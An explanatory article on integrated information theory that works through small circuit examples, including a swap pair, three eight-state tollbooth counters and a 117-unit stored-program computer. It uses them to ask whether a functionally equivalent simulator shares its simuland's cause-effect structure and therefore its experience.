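# Would a Functional Replica Have the Same Experience? Comparing the Cause-Effect Structure of a Simulator with That of Its Simuland

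## What is being compared, and how does integrated information theory measure it?

Computers simulate many physical systems, such as the weather, electronic circuits and small networks of nerve cells. Suppose that engineers one day simulate a whole human brain so well that, given any sequence of sights and sounds, the computer returns exactly the responses the brain would have produced. It would recognise the same faces and report the same headaches. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether it would feel those headaches. Some think it would have the brain's experiences because it does everything relevant that the brain does. Others think it could have very different experiences, or none.

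An experience is anything that feels like something to undergo, such as seeing a blue sky or having a headache, and a system is conscious when it has one. In this example, the brain that the engineers simulate is the simuland, and the computer that simulates it is the simulator. Two systems are functionally equivalent when they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. They are phenomenally equivalent when they have the same experience, or when neither has any. The dispute is about whether functional equivalence guarantees phenomenal equivalence.

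Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, lets us address this dispute by calculation, at least for very small systems. The calculation shows precisely what the theory implies, though it doesn't settle the dispute for someone who rejects the theory. It also requires some care about what it means for two systems to match.

### Four grades of match

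Functionally equivalent systems can differ internally. Consider a device that emits a pulse on every fourth tick of a clock. It can be built from two binary units, A and B, whose joint state (A first) cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the pulse emitted on each return to 00. It could also be built from three binary units that cycle through eight states, with two pulses per cycle. The two devices have the same inputs and outputs, but their internal states can't be matched one to one because one has four and the other has eight.

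A closer match requires the same sequence of whole-system states. Suppose someone builds the device from two units again, but runs them through 00, 01, 11 and 10. We can pair each state with the one at the same position in the original two-unit device's cycle. Each state then has exactly one counterpart, and paired states are always followed by paired states.

These two devices still differ in how their units act on one another. In the original, B flips at every tick regardless of A, while A flips only when B is 1, so influence runs only from B to A. In the other device, A copies B's previous state and B takes the opposite of A's previous state, so each influences the other. Two systems have the same causal relations between units only if their units can be paired one to one so that each unit depends on the others in its system in the same way as its partner does.

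Finally, two systems may have the same cause-effect structure, which is IIT's term for all the irreducible causes and effects that the parts of a system specify within it, together with their overlaps. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, warn against confusing this with a physical causal structure in the ordinary sense, which is the set of interactions between components. The cause-effect structure derives from those interactions and the system's current state. Two copies of one circuit therefore always have the same causal relations, but their cause-effect structures can differ when the copies are in different states.

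### What functionalists and IIT's proponents claim

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Two programs can produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different steps, and a computational functionalist may count only particular steps as the right computation. But if a digital computer can carry out those steps, then on this view a simulation that includes them is conscious, whether neurons or transistors carry them out. Defenders of the view support it partly with thought experiments in which working substitutes replace neurons one at a time.

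IIT's proponents instead claim that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a maximally irreducible physical system in its current state. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, add that this structure must account for every property of the experience with no further ingredients, so any difference in how two experiences feel must be a difference in structure. If they are right, two systems are phenomenally equivalent only if their cause-effect structures match, and their other properties matter only insofar as they bear on those structures. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, summarize the contrast with functionalism as "being is not doing". They claim that IIT's postulates are already enough to prove that present-day computers would not be phenomenally equivalent to people even if they were functionally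 equivalent.

That proof, if it succeeds, depends on a strong form of IIT. Barrett and colleagues distinguish this form, which identifies experiences with the theory's quantities everywhere in nature, from a weak form, in which related quantities only help to explain consciousness in particular experimental settings. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response, which is more varied and spreads further in conscious people than in people who are anaesthetised or in deep sleep. Barrett and colleagues regard that result as equally compatible with weak versions of the theory. What follows concerns the strong form, because only that form has implications for whether a simulator has experiences.

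### From experience to physical requirements

IIT starts from experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain and ask which of its activities produce experience. IIT's proponents list properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience, called axioms. They then translate each axiom into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience, called a postulate. In IIT, to exist physically means only to have cause-effect power, which is the ability to affect something and be affected by something.

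| Axiom | Every experience... | Postulate: the physical system must... |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | is something | have cause-effect power |
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | have that power over itself |
| Information | is this specific one | in its present state, pick out one specific cause and one specific effect |
| Integration | is one whole | do so as a whole, irreducibly to separate parts |
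| Exclusion | is definite, with neither less nor more in it | do so as one definite set of units |
| Composition | has a structure of parts and relations | contain subsets with their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

Albantakis and colleagues hold that a system is conscious if and only if it meets all the postulates. They get from the axioms to the postulates by what they call an "inference to a good explanation", not by deduction. So one can agree that every experience is a unity and still doubt that the unity has to consist in a physical system's irreducible power over itself. A functionalist will probably reject the theory at this step, before any mathematics is introduced.

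### Setting the system to every state

The calculation starts from the transition probability matrix (TPM), a table of the probability of each next state given each present state. The analyst fills it in by intervention, setting every unit to a chosen state, letting the system take one step, recording the next state, and repeating until the probabilities are clear for every possible state. Observation alone is not enough, because a running system visits only some of its states, and two units may change together without affecting each other if a third drives both.

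Albantakis and colleagues assume that the system has finitely many states and moves in discrete steps. They also assume that, given the present state of the whole system, the units' next states are independent of one another, so the probability of a joint next state is the product of the probabilities for the single units. Two binary units have four states, so their transition probability matrix (TPM) has sixteen entries. Ten binary units have 1,024 states and a TPM with over a million entries. The calculation uses only the TPM and the current state, so the material of the units and the purpose of the device matter only insofar as they affect the probabilities.

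Most systems of interest sit inside larger ones. A neuron has other neurons around it, and a memory chip has a processor. To assess the power of a set of units over itself, the analyst treats everything outside the set as background conditions. When looking forward to effects, one holds the background in its present state. Looking back to causes is harder, because the background may have been in some other state one step ago. Here one works out from the present state of the whole how probable each earlier background state was, and averages over them accordingly. The result is two TPMs for the candidate set, one for its effects and one for its causes. (An earlier version of the method used the present state of the background on both sides. For a system with no background the two versions agree.)

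### Intrinsic information

With the tables in hand, the analyst asks which effect the system, by being in its current state, specifies for itself. To specify a state, in this vocabulary, is to make it more probable than it would be by chance. Let s be the current state and x any possible next state. The intrinsic effect information that s has about x is

ii(effect) = p(x | s) × log₂( p(x | s) / p(x) )

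Here p(x | s) is the probability that the system goes to x after being set to s, and p(x) is the probability that it goes to x after being set to a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely. The logarithm measures how much s raises the probability of x above chance. The factor in front of the logarithm measures how much the system's power is concentrated on x rather than spread over other states.

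The formula for causes has the same shape. With x now a possible previous state,

ii(cause) = q(x | s) × log₂( p(s | x) / p(s) )

The logarithm compares the probability that x leads to s with the probability that a randomly chosen state leads to s. The factor in front, q(x | s), is the backward probability, which is the probability that the system was in x one step ago given that it is in s now. Bayes' rule gives this probability, again on the assumption that all earlier states were equally likely to begin with. The theory's proponents make this assumption because they want to measure what the system can do to itself, and how often it actually visits a state depends on its history and surroundings.

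For each direction, one keeps the state x with the highest value, labeled e for effect and c for cause. This value is measured in "ibits", which are bits of information weighted by a probability.

Because of the weighting, a little noise greatly reduces intrinsic information. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) computed the intrinsic information of four deterministic binary units and found 4 ibits each for the cause and the effect. Both values fell to 1.95 when they made a single unit unreliable, so that it went to its usual next state with probability 0.6 and to the opposite one with probability 0.4. Redundancy also reduced the values. When they instead gave one unit the same input-output rule as another, two past states could have led to the present one, and the values fell to 1.5 for the cause and 3 for the effect.

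### Cutting the system at its weakest point

A high value of intrinsic information does not show that a candidate is one system. Two unconnected circuits, treated as a single candidate, together have plenty of intrinsic information. So the next step is to cut the candidate into parts and measure what it loses.

Cutting a connection means replacing its signal with random noise. A partition, written θ, divides the units into two or more parts and cuts each part's inputs, outputs, or both. Marshall and colleagues explain why the cuts need a direction. If a unit receives signals from the rest of the system but sends none back, cutting its connections in both directions would disrupt the system and make the unit look like a genuine member. Cutting only its outputs changes nothing, because it has none, and this shows that the unit is not a genuine member.

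For a given partition the losses on the two sides are

φe(θ) = p(e | s) × log₂( p(e | s) / pθ(e | s) )

φc(θ) = q(c | s) × log₂( p(s | c) / pθ(s | c) )

where pθ is the probability once noise has replaced the cut connections. These have the form of intrinsic information, with the cut system in the place of chance. If a cut happens to raise a probability, the loss counts as zero. A system must both take and make a difference to itself, so the value for the partition is the smaller of the two:

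φs(θ) = min( φc(θ), φe(θ) )

A system can usually be cut in many ways, and the theory measures its integration at its weakest point, called the minimum partition. Cutting many connections tends to do more damage than cutting few, so a search for the least raw damage would favour cutting off single units, even where the system is most weakly joined between two large halves. To correct for this, one divides φs(θ) by the largest value it could take for that partition in any system, which Marshall and colleagues proved equal to the number of possible connections that the partition cuts. The minimum partition is the one with the lowest ratio, and the system integrated information, φs, is its undivided value of φs(θ). If two partitions tie for the lowest ratio, φs is the larger of their undivided values.

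These formulas, and those for intrinsic information, come from IIT 4.0, which Albantakis and colleagues published in October 2023. The version matters because *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) has since revised φs, and under the revised measure any fully deterministic system scores zero.

### The swap pair

The smallest useful example has two binary units, A and B, with nothing around them. In this system, called the swap pair, each unit takes the other's previous state at every step. In the comparison system, each of the two units copies its own previous state instead. The full behaviour of both systems fits in a small table, with A's state written first.

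| Present state | Next state of the swap pair | Next state of the self-copying pair |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

An observer cannot distinguish the two pairs by watching them in state 11, because both stay in that state. The observer has to set them to 01 or 10 to see a difference, which is a good reason to build the TPM by intervention.

From state 10, the swap pair goes to 01 with probability 1. A randomly chosen present state leads to 01 with probability 1/4, since exactly one of the four states does so. The intrinsic effect information is therefore 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 ibits. Only 01 could have led to 10, and the same arithmetic gives 2 ibits for the cause. Each state of the self-copying pair also has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so that pair also has 2 ibits for both cause and effect, and intrinsic information does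 not distinguish the two systems.

Cutting connections shows whether the swap pair is irreducible. Replacing the signal from B to A with noise makes A's next state random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of reaching 01 drops from 1 to 1/2, so the loss is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 ibit. This cuts one connection, so the ratio of loss to connections cut is 1. By symmetry, cutting from A to B gives the same result. Cutting both ways makes both next states random, which lowers the probability to 1/4. The loss is then 2 ibits over two connections, so the ratio is still 1. The losses are the same on the cause side. All the partitions therefore tie, and the rule for ties selects the larger loss before division, which gives φs = 2 ibits. Someone who finds that rule arbitrary could use the smaller value and get 1 ibit, but the pair is irreducible either way.

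In the self-copying pair, the connection between A and B carries no signal, so adding noise to it leaves the probability of the next state at 1. Because log₂ 1 = 0, φs is 0, and according to IIT the two units do not form one system.

### Exclusion

In IIT, the exclusion rule says that among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φs is conscious. This set is called a complex. Without the rule, one brain would contain an enormous number of overlapping minds, because in any sizeable network many overlapping sets have a φs above zero. To identify the complexes, the analyst finds the set with the highest φs in the whole network, removes its units, and repeats the search on the remaining ones. The search should also cover different grains, so that a complex may consist of macro units, which are groups of smaller units that the analyst treats as one.

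The swap pair is a complex. Neither unit has power over itself, because its next state depends only on the other unit, so each alone has a φs of 0, against 2 ibits for the pair. Each self-copying unit, by contrast, alone has a φs of 1 ibit, by the formula for intrinsic information applied to one binary unit, and so is a complex by itself. Taken literally, IIT implies that the swap pair has one experience and the self-copying units have two, all of them minimal. Readers who find this absurd have a reason to doubt the theory. Tononi and Boly accept that such tiny complexes exist in great numbers, and describe them as "ontological dust" that is not conscious in any meaningful way.

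In larger networks the outcome is often hard to guess. Marshall and colleagues analysed eight noisy units and found three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φs = 0.49), a ring of five units (0.12), and a very noisy pair (0.06). They also measured φs as the ring grew from one unit to five. With up to four units φs stayed low, because one could always cut the newest unit's inputs without cutting a strong connection. φs rose when the fifth unit closed the ring, because every cut then broke a strong connection.

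Under integrated information theory, a system can look unified from outside without being conscious as a whole. Albantakis and colleagues examined a six-unit network that has a φs of 0.15 and behaves as an integrated system to an outside observer. But four of its units have a φs of 0.27 among themselves, so those four form the complex and the six together have no experience. Likewise, a set of units in a simulator is not conscious, however well integrated, if some part of the machine, or some larger system that includes it, has a higher φs than that set.

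The exclusion rule is less well supported than the cuts. Barrett and colleagues point out that exclusion, unlike the other axioms, is not obvious from introspection, though they regard it as a reasonable assumption. The theory's proponents also need a further principle, that "what exists is what exists the most", to get from the axiom to the choice of the highest φs. These doubts apply to any verdict on a simulator that depends on exclusion, but not to one that depends only on φs being zero.

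### Distinctions, relations and Φ

φs identifies the complex, but it is a single number and cannot describe what an experience is like. For that one has to unfold the complex, which means repeating much the same analysis for every subset of its units.

Any subset of the complex's units can serve as a mechanism. For each set of units in the complex that the mechanism might affect, we compute the effect it specifies on them, with random noise in place of all the other units. We then cut the mechanism off from those units, or split the two into separately connected parts, and measure the loss across the weakest cut. The mechanism has its effect on the set of units with the greatest loss. We find its cause in the same way. The smaller of the two losses is the mechanism's own integrated information, φd. If φd is above zero, and the cause and effect agree with the states c and e that the complex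 specifies as a whole, then the mechanism, its cause and its effect together form a distinction.

When the causes or effects of several distinctions overlap, meaning they include the same units in the same states, a relation with value φr binds them. φr is calculated by dividing each distinction's φd by the number of different units in its cause and effect, multiplying by the number of units in the overlap, and taking the lowest result. A distinction can also have a relation to itself, if its cause and effect overlap. The distinctions and relations together are the cause-effect structure. The sum of their values is the structure integrated information, Φ, which in IIT is the amount of consciousness.

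When the swap pair is in state 10, unit A is on and unit B is off. A's cause is that B was on, and its effect is that B will be on, with φd = 1 ibit. B's cause is that A was off, and its effect is that A will be off, also with φd = 1 ibit. The two units together specify nothing beyond what each specifies separately, so there is no third distinction. The two distinctions concern different units and do not overlap with each other, but each one's cause and effect fall on the same unit in the same state, which yields two self-relations of 1 ibit each. Adding the distinctions and self-relations gives Φ = 4 ibits.

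Each self-copying unit is its own complex, with one distinction and one self-relation, and so has a Φ of 2. The two units together total 4, the same as the swap pair, but on IIT's account they have two experiences and the swap pair has one. Because equal totals can hide this kind of difference, comparing a simulator with its simuland requires comparing their structures complex by complex.

φs and Φ can also diverge widely. Albantakis and colleagues computed both for a ring of six units in which each copies the one before it with a little noise. The ring is a respectable complex, with a φs of 1.74, but since its only distinctions are those of single units, Φ comes to just 7.65. Six units with varied cross-connections also formed a complex. It had 27 of the 63 possible distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations, and a Φ of 11,452.

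Another of their examples is directly relevant to simulation because it separates what a unit is doing from what it could do. They took a network of five units, A to E, in a state with E on, and found 23 distinctions, 13,740 relations and a Φ of 22.26. With E off but still working, the number of distinctions stayed the same and Φ was somewhat lower. Then they fixed E permanently off. Every unit was in the same state as before, but E could no longer respond to anything. The complex shrank to the other four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35. If IIT is true, the experience changes even though a recording of which units are on and off would not reveal any difference.

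The calculation uses only the TPM and the current state. Two isolated systems therefore have the same cause-effect structure if their units correspond one for one, have the same causal relations, and are in corresponding states. By IIT's identity claim, they also have the same experience, so an artificial copy could in principle be phenomenally equivalent to the original. However, the correspondence must hold between physical units. A program may contain a variable for every neuron, but IIT analyzes the hardware that stores and updates those variables, and that hardware has its own causal relations.

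The size of the calculation limits which systems anyone can compare. A complex of n binary units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and every combination of distinctions is a possible relation. Two units therefore allow at most three distinctions and seven relations, while six allow 63 distinctions and about nine billion billion relations. There are shortcuts for summing the relations' values, but the search over subsets and partitions also grows very quickly. More fundamentally, Barrett and colleagues judge that Φ is not even well-defined for real physical systems, and nobody has computed it for one; the quantities that researchers have measured in brains are proxies. Exact comparisons between a simulator and its simuland are therefore limited to idealised networks of a few units, and any conclusion about a brain and a computer is an extrapolation from them.

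## Can systems that do the same thing have different cause-effect structures?

According to IIT, systems that do the same thing can have different cause-effect structures, and two units are enough to show it. The two-unit pulse devices described earlier have the same outputs, and their whole-system states match one to one. In the original device, A has no influence on B, so cutting the connection from A to B makes no difference and φs is 0. In the other device, each unit depends only on its partner, and φs is 2 ibits, as for the swap pair. If IIT is right, the original device is two complexes and the other is one.

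Albantakis and colleagues give a larger demonstration with three circuits. Two of these hold together equally well and still have very different structures.

### Three circuits that count to eight

A tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins could count them with a circuit of three binary units. The circuit's input is 1 when a coin arrives and 0 otherwise. Each coin moves the circuit to the next of its eight states, and without a coin it stays in its current state. The output switches on at the eighth coin, when the circuit returns to its starting state.

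All three circuits do this, so they are functionally equivalent. Their whole-system state diagrams also have the same form, a single loop of eight states. Each circuit starts at 000, then moves to 100 and 010, but the remaining states come in a different order in each because the units interact differently. Albantakis and colleagues calculated the cause-effect structures with each circuit in state 100.

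| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Circuit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between units | every unit affects the others and depends on them | every unit affects the others and depends on them | one-way, from A to B and C |
| φs of the three units | 2 ibits | 2 ibits | 0 |
| Complexes | one, of all three units | one, of all three units | three smaller ones |
| Distinctions | six of a possible seven | fewer, and completely different | very few in each complex |
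| Φ | 21.01 ibits | 3.64 ibits | low in each complex |

(In an earlier version of the paper, Albantakis and colleagues counted two complexes in Circuit 3, with the same values of φs and Φ for the other circuits.)

Circuits 1 and 2 are equally strong at their weakest points, but Φ rises steeply with the number of distinctions, since six distinctions allow up to 63 relations and three allow only seven. If IIT is true, Circuit 1 has nearly six times as much consciousness as Circuit 2, and their experiences differ in kind. Circuit 3 counts coins as well as the other two, but according to IIT it has no experience as a whole.

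These values apply when the input is on. When it is off, every unit keeps its own state, as in the self-copying pair, so φs is 0 for all three circuits. Taken literally, the theory implies that Circuit 1 is a single conscious system only while it is registering a coin.

### Why one state diagram allows different structures

A diagram of whole-system states shows each state as a point with an arrow to the next. It leaves out which units are on in each state, which IIT's calculation requires. Two simple designs for an eight-step counter illustrate this. Both start with the same three states as the circuits above.

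| Coins counted | Binary counter (ABC) | Shift register (ABC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 011 | 011 |
| 7 | 111 | 001 |

In the binary counter, A flips with every coin. B flips if A is on, and C flips if A and B are both on. In the shift register, B copies A's previous state and C copies B's. A takes the opposite of C's previous state, except when A is on and B is off, in which case it copies C.

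We can match the two designs perfectly by pairing the states in each row, but this pairing doesn't match individual units. A alternates between on and off in the binary counter, and no unit in the shift register does. So no unit in the register corresponds to A, even if we rename the units, swap "on" and "off", or start the pairing at another point in the loop. We can tell whether the number of coins is odd by looking only at A in the counter, but we have to look at all three units in the register.

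The units therefore have different causal roles, even where the two designs seem to do the same thing. Both go from 100 to 010. C stays off in the counter because it keeps its own state unless A and B are both on, and in the register because it copies B, which is off. If we intervene by switching C on in state 100, giving 101, the counter goes to 011 and the register goes to 110. The intervention changes C's own next state in the counter and A's next state in the register.

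The two systems therefore differ in φs, IIT's measure of integration. In the counter, A receives nothing from B or C. A cut that blocks signals from them to A changes nothing, so φs is 0 and each unit is a complex by itself. In the register, influence runs from A to B to C and back to A, so every cut severs a working connection and φs is above zero in every state.

Only 48 of the 40,320 ways to reassign the eight states of three binary units among themselves preserve the units' causal roles. These combine the six ways to rename the units with the eight ways to choose which units to swap "on" and "off" in. All other relabellings mix the units up. For instance, *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) contains another tollbooth circuit that also cycles through eight states, starting with 000, 110, 010 and 101, but each of its units depends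 on all three.

### Every three-unit loop

*Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) examines how much cause-effect structure can vary among systems that do the same thing. It analyses all 40,320 systems of three binary units in which every state has exactly one successor and one predecessor. Of these, 5,040 run through all eight states in a single loop and so share one state diagram. At most 48 systems can be identical except for their labels, so the 5,040 must include at least 105 kinds of system with different causal relations.

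In all of these systems the present state fully determines the next one, and each has 3 bits by the usual measures of predictability. Albantakis and Tononi instead calculated how much irreducible information each subset of units specifies about the previous state and about the next state, and added up the results. They also searched for the one-way cut that destroys the least of this information, and called the loss Φ⊆. A system with a Φ⊆ of zero is reducible. These measures are simpler than those of IIT 4.0, so the values can be compared within this group but not with the ibit values above.

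Four of the single-loop systems illustrate the range. The totals are for state 011.

| System | Wiring | Information specified by the parts (bits) | Φ⊆ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A flips itself and influences B one way; C copies B | 7.11 | 0 |
| b | B copies another unit; A is on if exactly one of its inputs was on | 7.63 | 0.84 |
| c | A flips itself and influences B and C one way | 8.58 | 0 |
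| d | every unit depends on all three in a nonlinear way | 10.43 | 1.50 |

The parts of system c specify more information than those of system b, yet c is reducible and b is not. So the total information that the parts specify doesn't determine whether they form one system.

Systems a and d differ most clearly in how their parts constrain each unit's next state. From 011, system a goes to 111 and system d goes to 101. In d, A and B together determine A's next state, A and C determine B's, and B and C determine C's. In a, unit A determines its own next state and B determines C's. Among the single units and pairs in a, only C specifies anything about B's next state, making it 75% likely that B will be off. B will in fact be on, but only the state of the whole system determines this with certainty.

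Albantakis and Tononi also compared each of the 40,320 systems with one that goes through the same states in reverse. More than half of these pairs differed in the information their parts specify, in Φ⊆, or in both. Reversing the order of the states generally requires different wiring. In one example, unit A receives no input from unit C in the original system, but in the reversed system every unit depends on all three.

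A shared state diagram does not guarantee the same behaviour, either. The tollbooth's output depends only on whether the system is in state 000, so the order of the other seven states does not affect the gate. The order does matter if the surroundings respond to those other states. Albantakis and Tononi built an example from an "agent" of three units, A, B and C, and an environment of one unit, E, which changes its own state whenever the agent is in state 111. When they replaced the agent with another that had an equivalent state diagram, the combined system behaved differently, and they had to alter E's mechanism to restore the original behaviour. Even then, the agent was usually no longer the most integrated part. A, B and C together had the highest Φ⊆ in all sixteen states of the original system, but B and C alone had the highest in fourteen of the altered system's states.

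One can generalise only so far from the tollbooth, because a brain drives many separate muscles. A replica could not rearrange its internal states as freely as a coin counter can, unless extra machinery translated them for the rest of the body. The examples show that systems with the same function can have different structures, but not how much the structures can differ when the function is as demanding as a person's behaviour. Albantakis and colleagues make the much stronger claim that a purely feed-forward system with a φs of 0 could reproduce the behaviour of any discrete system with feedback. This claim is central to the dispute over whether IIT is testable.

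### What the circuits establish

How directly these results conflict with computational functionalism depends on what counts as the same computation. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's input-output function, the algorithm that produces it, and the physical structure that carries out the algorithm. They report that some philosophers characterise an algorithm by its sequence of state transitions, while others dispute that there is any objective way to say which algorithm a physical system runs. If the sequence is enough to identify the algorithm, the three tollbooth circuits run the same one. A functionalist who accepts this and thinks that experience depends only on the algorithm has to say that all three have the same experience or that none has any. A functionalist who also requires the parts to interact in the same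 way can agree with IIT that the circuits differ in a relevant respect.

We can't determine from the circuits which view is correct. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, conclude that functional equivalence does not imply phenomenal equivalence, but they derive this from IIT's requirements, and the calculations are not evidence for those requirements. We also can't test the conclusion on the circuits, because they can't report experience. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, accepts that we can validate a theory of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. She defends small models because they make a theory's implications precise and expose any incoherence. That seems right, but this precision helps critics as much as defenders. Anyone who finds it incredible that two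 coin counters could differ in experience because of their wiring now has an exact example to cite against IIT.

The conclusions also depend on the version of the theory. The tollbooth circuits are deterministic, so under the 2025 revision of φs none of the three would contain a complex. They would be phenomenally equivalent because none would have any experience. Finding out whether the revised theory still distinguishes them would require adding noise to the units and repeating the calculation.

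Each of these circuits has its own way of counting built into its connections, and none simulates another by running a program. A computer keeps the same connections whichever system it simulates.

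## What happens when a stored-program computer simulates a four-unit system?

IIT's proponents suspected for years that fixed wiring of this kind would keep a computer from being conscious as a whole. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch expected digital computers to have very low Φ, because each transistor's behavior depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. In 2021 Albantakis and Tononi wrote that a computer would "likely" break down into many parts, whatever software it ran. These were conjectures about computers in general, and neither included a calculation for a particular machine.

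In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) designed a very small computer unit by unit, programmed it to simulate a system of four logic gates, and calculated how the two systems compare under IIT.

### The simuland and the simulator

PQRS is a system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. A logic gate is a device whose inputs fully determine its output, which is either on or off. PQRS therefore has sixteen states, each with exactly one successor. 64 bits are enough to describe its whole behaviour, because each of the sixteen states needs four bits to specify its successor.

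The simulator has 117 binary units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, compare its layout to that of a von Neumann computer, the standard design in which a memory holds the program and all data pass through shared processing circuitry. It has these parts:

| Part | Function |
|---|---|
| Data registers | hold the current state of the simulation, with one unit (P′, Q′, R′ or S′) for each unit of PQRS |
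| Program and instruction registers | hold the transition probability matrix (TPM) of PQRS in coded form |
| Multiplexer | combines the current state with the stored TPM to produce the next state |
| Buffer units | hold the next state until the data registers are ready for it |
| Clock and frequency dividers | determine when the data registers change |

A multiplexer is a circuit that passes on one of its many inputs at a time, and a second group of signals determines which one. Here the simulated state selects among inputs from the stored table. A frequency divider turns a fast series of pulses into a slower one, for instance by changing its state only at every second pulse.

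### One simulated update

PQRS moves to its next state in a single tick. The computer takes eight ticks to do the same.

At the start of the eight ticks, the data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′ hold the present state of PQRS. Their signals travel to the multiplexer, which selects the matching entries from the stored table. These entries give the next state, which waits in the buffers. Until the clock opens the registers, they keep the old state, because the multiplexer needs all of it to find the complete new one. If P′ changed early, the machine would compute the next state of Q′ from a mixture of old and new values. At the end of the eight ticks, the clock opens the registers, they copy the contents of the buffers, and the next cycle begins.

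Someone who looks at the four data registers once every eight ticks therefore sees the same sequence of states as in PQRS, for as long as both systems run. The match also holds when we intervene. If we flip Q′ just after the registers have changed, the multiplexer selects a different row of the table, and the simulation continues as PQRS would have if we had flipped Q.

The simulator matches the simuland more closely than functional equivalence requires. The tollbooth circuits had the same outputs and the same loop of states, but in most pairs of designs no unit of one corresponded to any unit of the other. Here, every unit of the simuland has a counterpart in the simulator that is in the same state at the right moments. But the computer lacks the simuland's causal relations. Any gate of PQRS that acts on another does so directly, within one tick, whereas P′ can influence Q′ only through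 the multiplexer, the buffers and the clock.

### What the calculation found

Marshall and colleagues report the following comparison, at the level of single units and single ticks.

| | PQRS | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Ticks for each simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole | above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | one, of all four units | 24 small ones |
| Distinctions and relations | many | few in each complex |
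| Φ | high for a system of its size | 6 or less in each complex |

Four units allow at most 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations among them, so even a system as small as PQRS can have an elaborate structure. The computer has far more units but no comparable structure. The swap pair has a Φ of 4 ibits and the first of the three tollbooth circuits has a Φ of 21.01 ibits, so each of the computer's 24 complexes is closer in Φ to the swap pair than to a good three-unit counter.

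*Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022), an essay on free will since updated to include the study, identifies some of the fragments as subsets such as the memory registers and the clock. Their cause-effect structures bear no relation to that of PQRS. If IIT is true, PQRS has one small experience and the computer as a whole has none, so the two systems are functionally equivalent but not phenomenally equivalent.

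IIT defines every complex as conscious to some degree, so the computer should contain 24 minimal experiences, although Marshall and colleagues write that standard computer architectures "do not give rise to consciousness". Tononi and colleagues prefer to call the computer an aggregate of "dust", in line with the theory's treatment of very small complexes elsewhere. On either description, the computer is not phenomenally equivalent to PQRS, because none of the 24 complexes has the structure of PQRS.

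Marshall and colleagues explain that the computer's layout permits shortcuts in this calculation that would not be available for a network with richer connections. Shortcuts are needed because a system of 117 binary units has more than 10³⁵ states, whereas a typical IIT example, according to Albantakis, has only three to six units. A set's φs is zero if even one cut makes no difference to the set, and any set in which influence runs only one way has such a cut. One can therefore discard enormous numbers of candidate sets without computing their φs, and search only where the wiring forms loops.

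The comparison is a calculation on a fully specified, idealised machine, and Marshall and colleagues report that it has the same outcome whichever state the system is in. The count of 24 complexes depends on the disputed exclusion rule, but the φs of zero doesn't. Without exclusion, one would also have to check whether any overlapping set with a lower φs resembled PQRS.

Like the tollbooth results, this one belongs to IIT 4.0. Under the 2025 revision of φs, PQRS would score zero along with the computer.

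### Which features of the wiring break the computer up?

Sparse connections, the basis of Tononi and Koch's early conjecture, help to explain why the fragments of a computer have a low Φ, but not why there are fragments. When each unit depends on only a few others, groups of units specify little that their members don't specify separately, which limits the number of distinctions. But a sparsely connected system can still be a complex. In the six-unit ring discussed earlier, each unit depends on just one other, which is as sparse as a connected system can be, and the ring is a complex with a φs of 1.74.

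Marshall and colleagues emphasize modular construction and bottlenecks, which are narrow channels through which all influence between large parts of the machine has to pass. Bottlenecks matter because a system's φs is measured across its weakest point, the minimum partition. Suppose one group of fifty deterministic units can influence another group of fifty only through a single wire that ends at one unit. Replacing the wire's signal with noise makes only that unit unreliable, so the probability of the system's next state falls at worst from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit on the effect side. Dividing this loss by the 2,500 possible connections from the first group to the second gives such a low ratio that the cut will usually be the minimum partition. If it is, the φs of the hundred-unit system can't exceed 1 ibit, however much the units within each group affect one another. A small set of units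 inside one group can easily have a higher φs, in which case that set, rather than the whole system, is the complex.

But a bottleneck of this kind only makes φs low, and the computer's φs is exactly zero. For φs to be zero, some cut must make no difference to the system. To see how such cuts arise, we can design a much smaller machine to simulate the swap pair, two units A and B that each take the other's previous state.

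The machine has two registers, A′ and B′, and eight program units that store the swap pair's table, with two bits for each of its four states. Each program unit keeps its state from one tick to the next. The first version has no clock. At each tick, A′ and B′ directly take the values of the two bits stored for their current joint state.

The ten units together have a φs of 0. The program influences the registers but they don't influence it, so blocking the signals from the registers to the program changes nothing. With the program as their background, the registers A′ and B′ follow the same table as A and B, tick for tick. They form a complex with a φs of 2 ibits, a Φ of 4 and the same structure as the swap pair. According to IIT 4.0, they would also have the same experience as that pair. If we load the table of the self-copying pair instead, the registers split into two complexes. So a stored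 program is not enough to prevent a match, and in this design changing the software changes the cause-effect structure.

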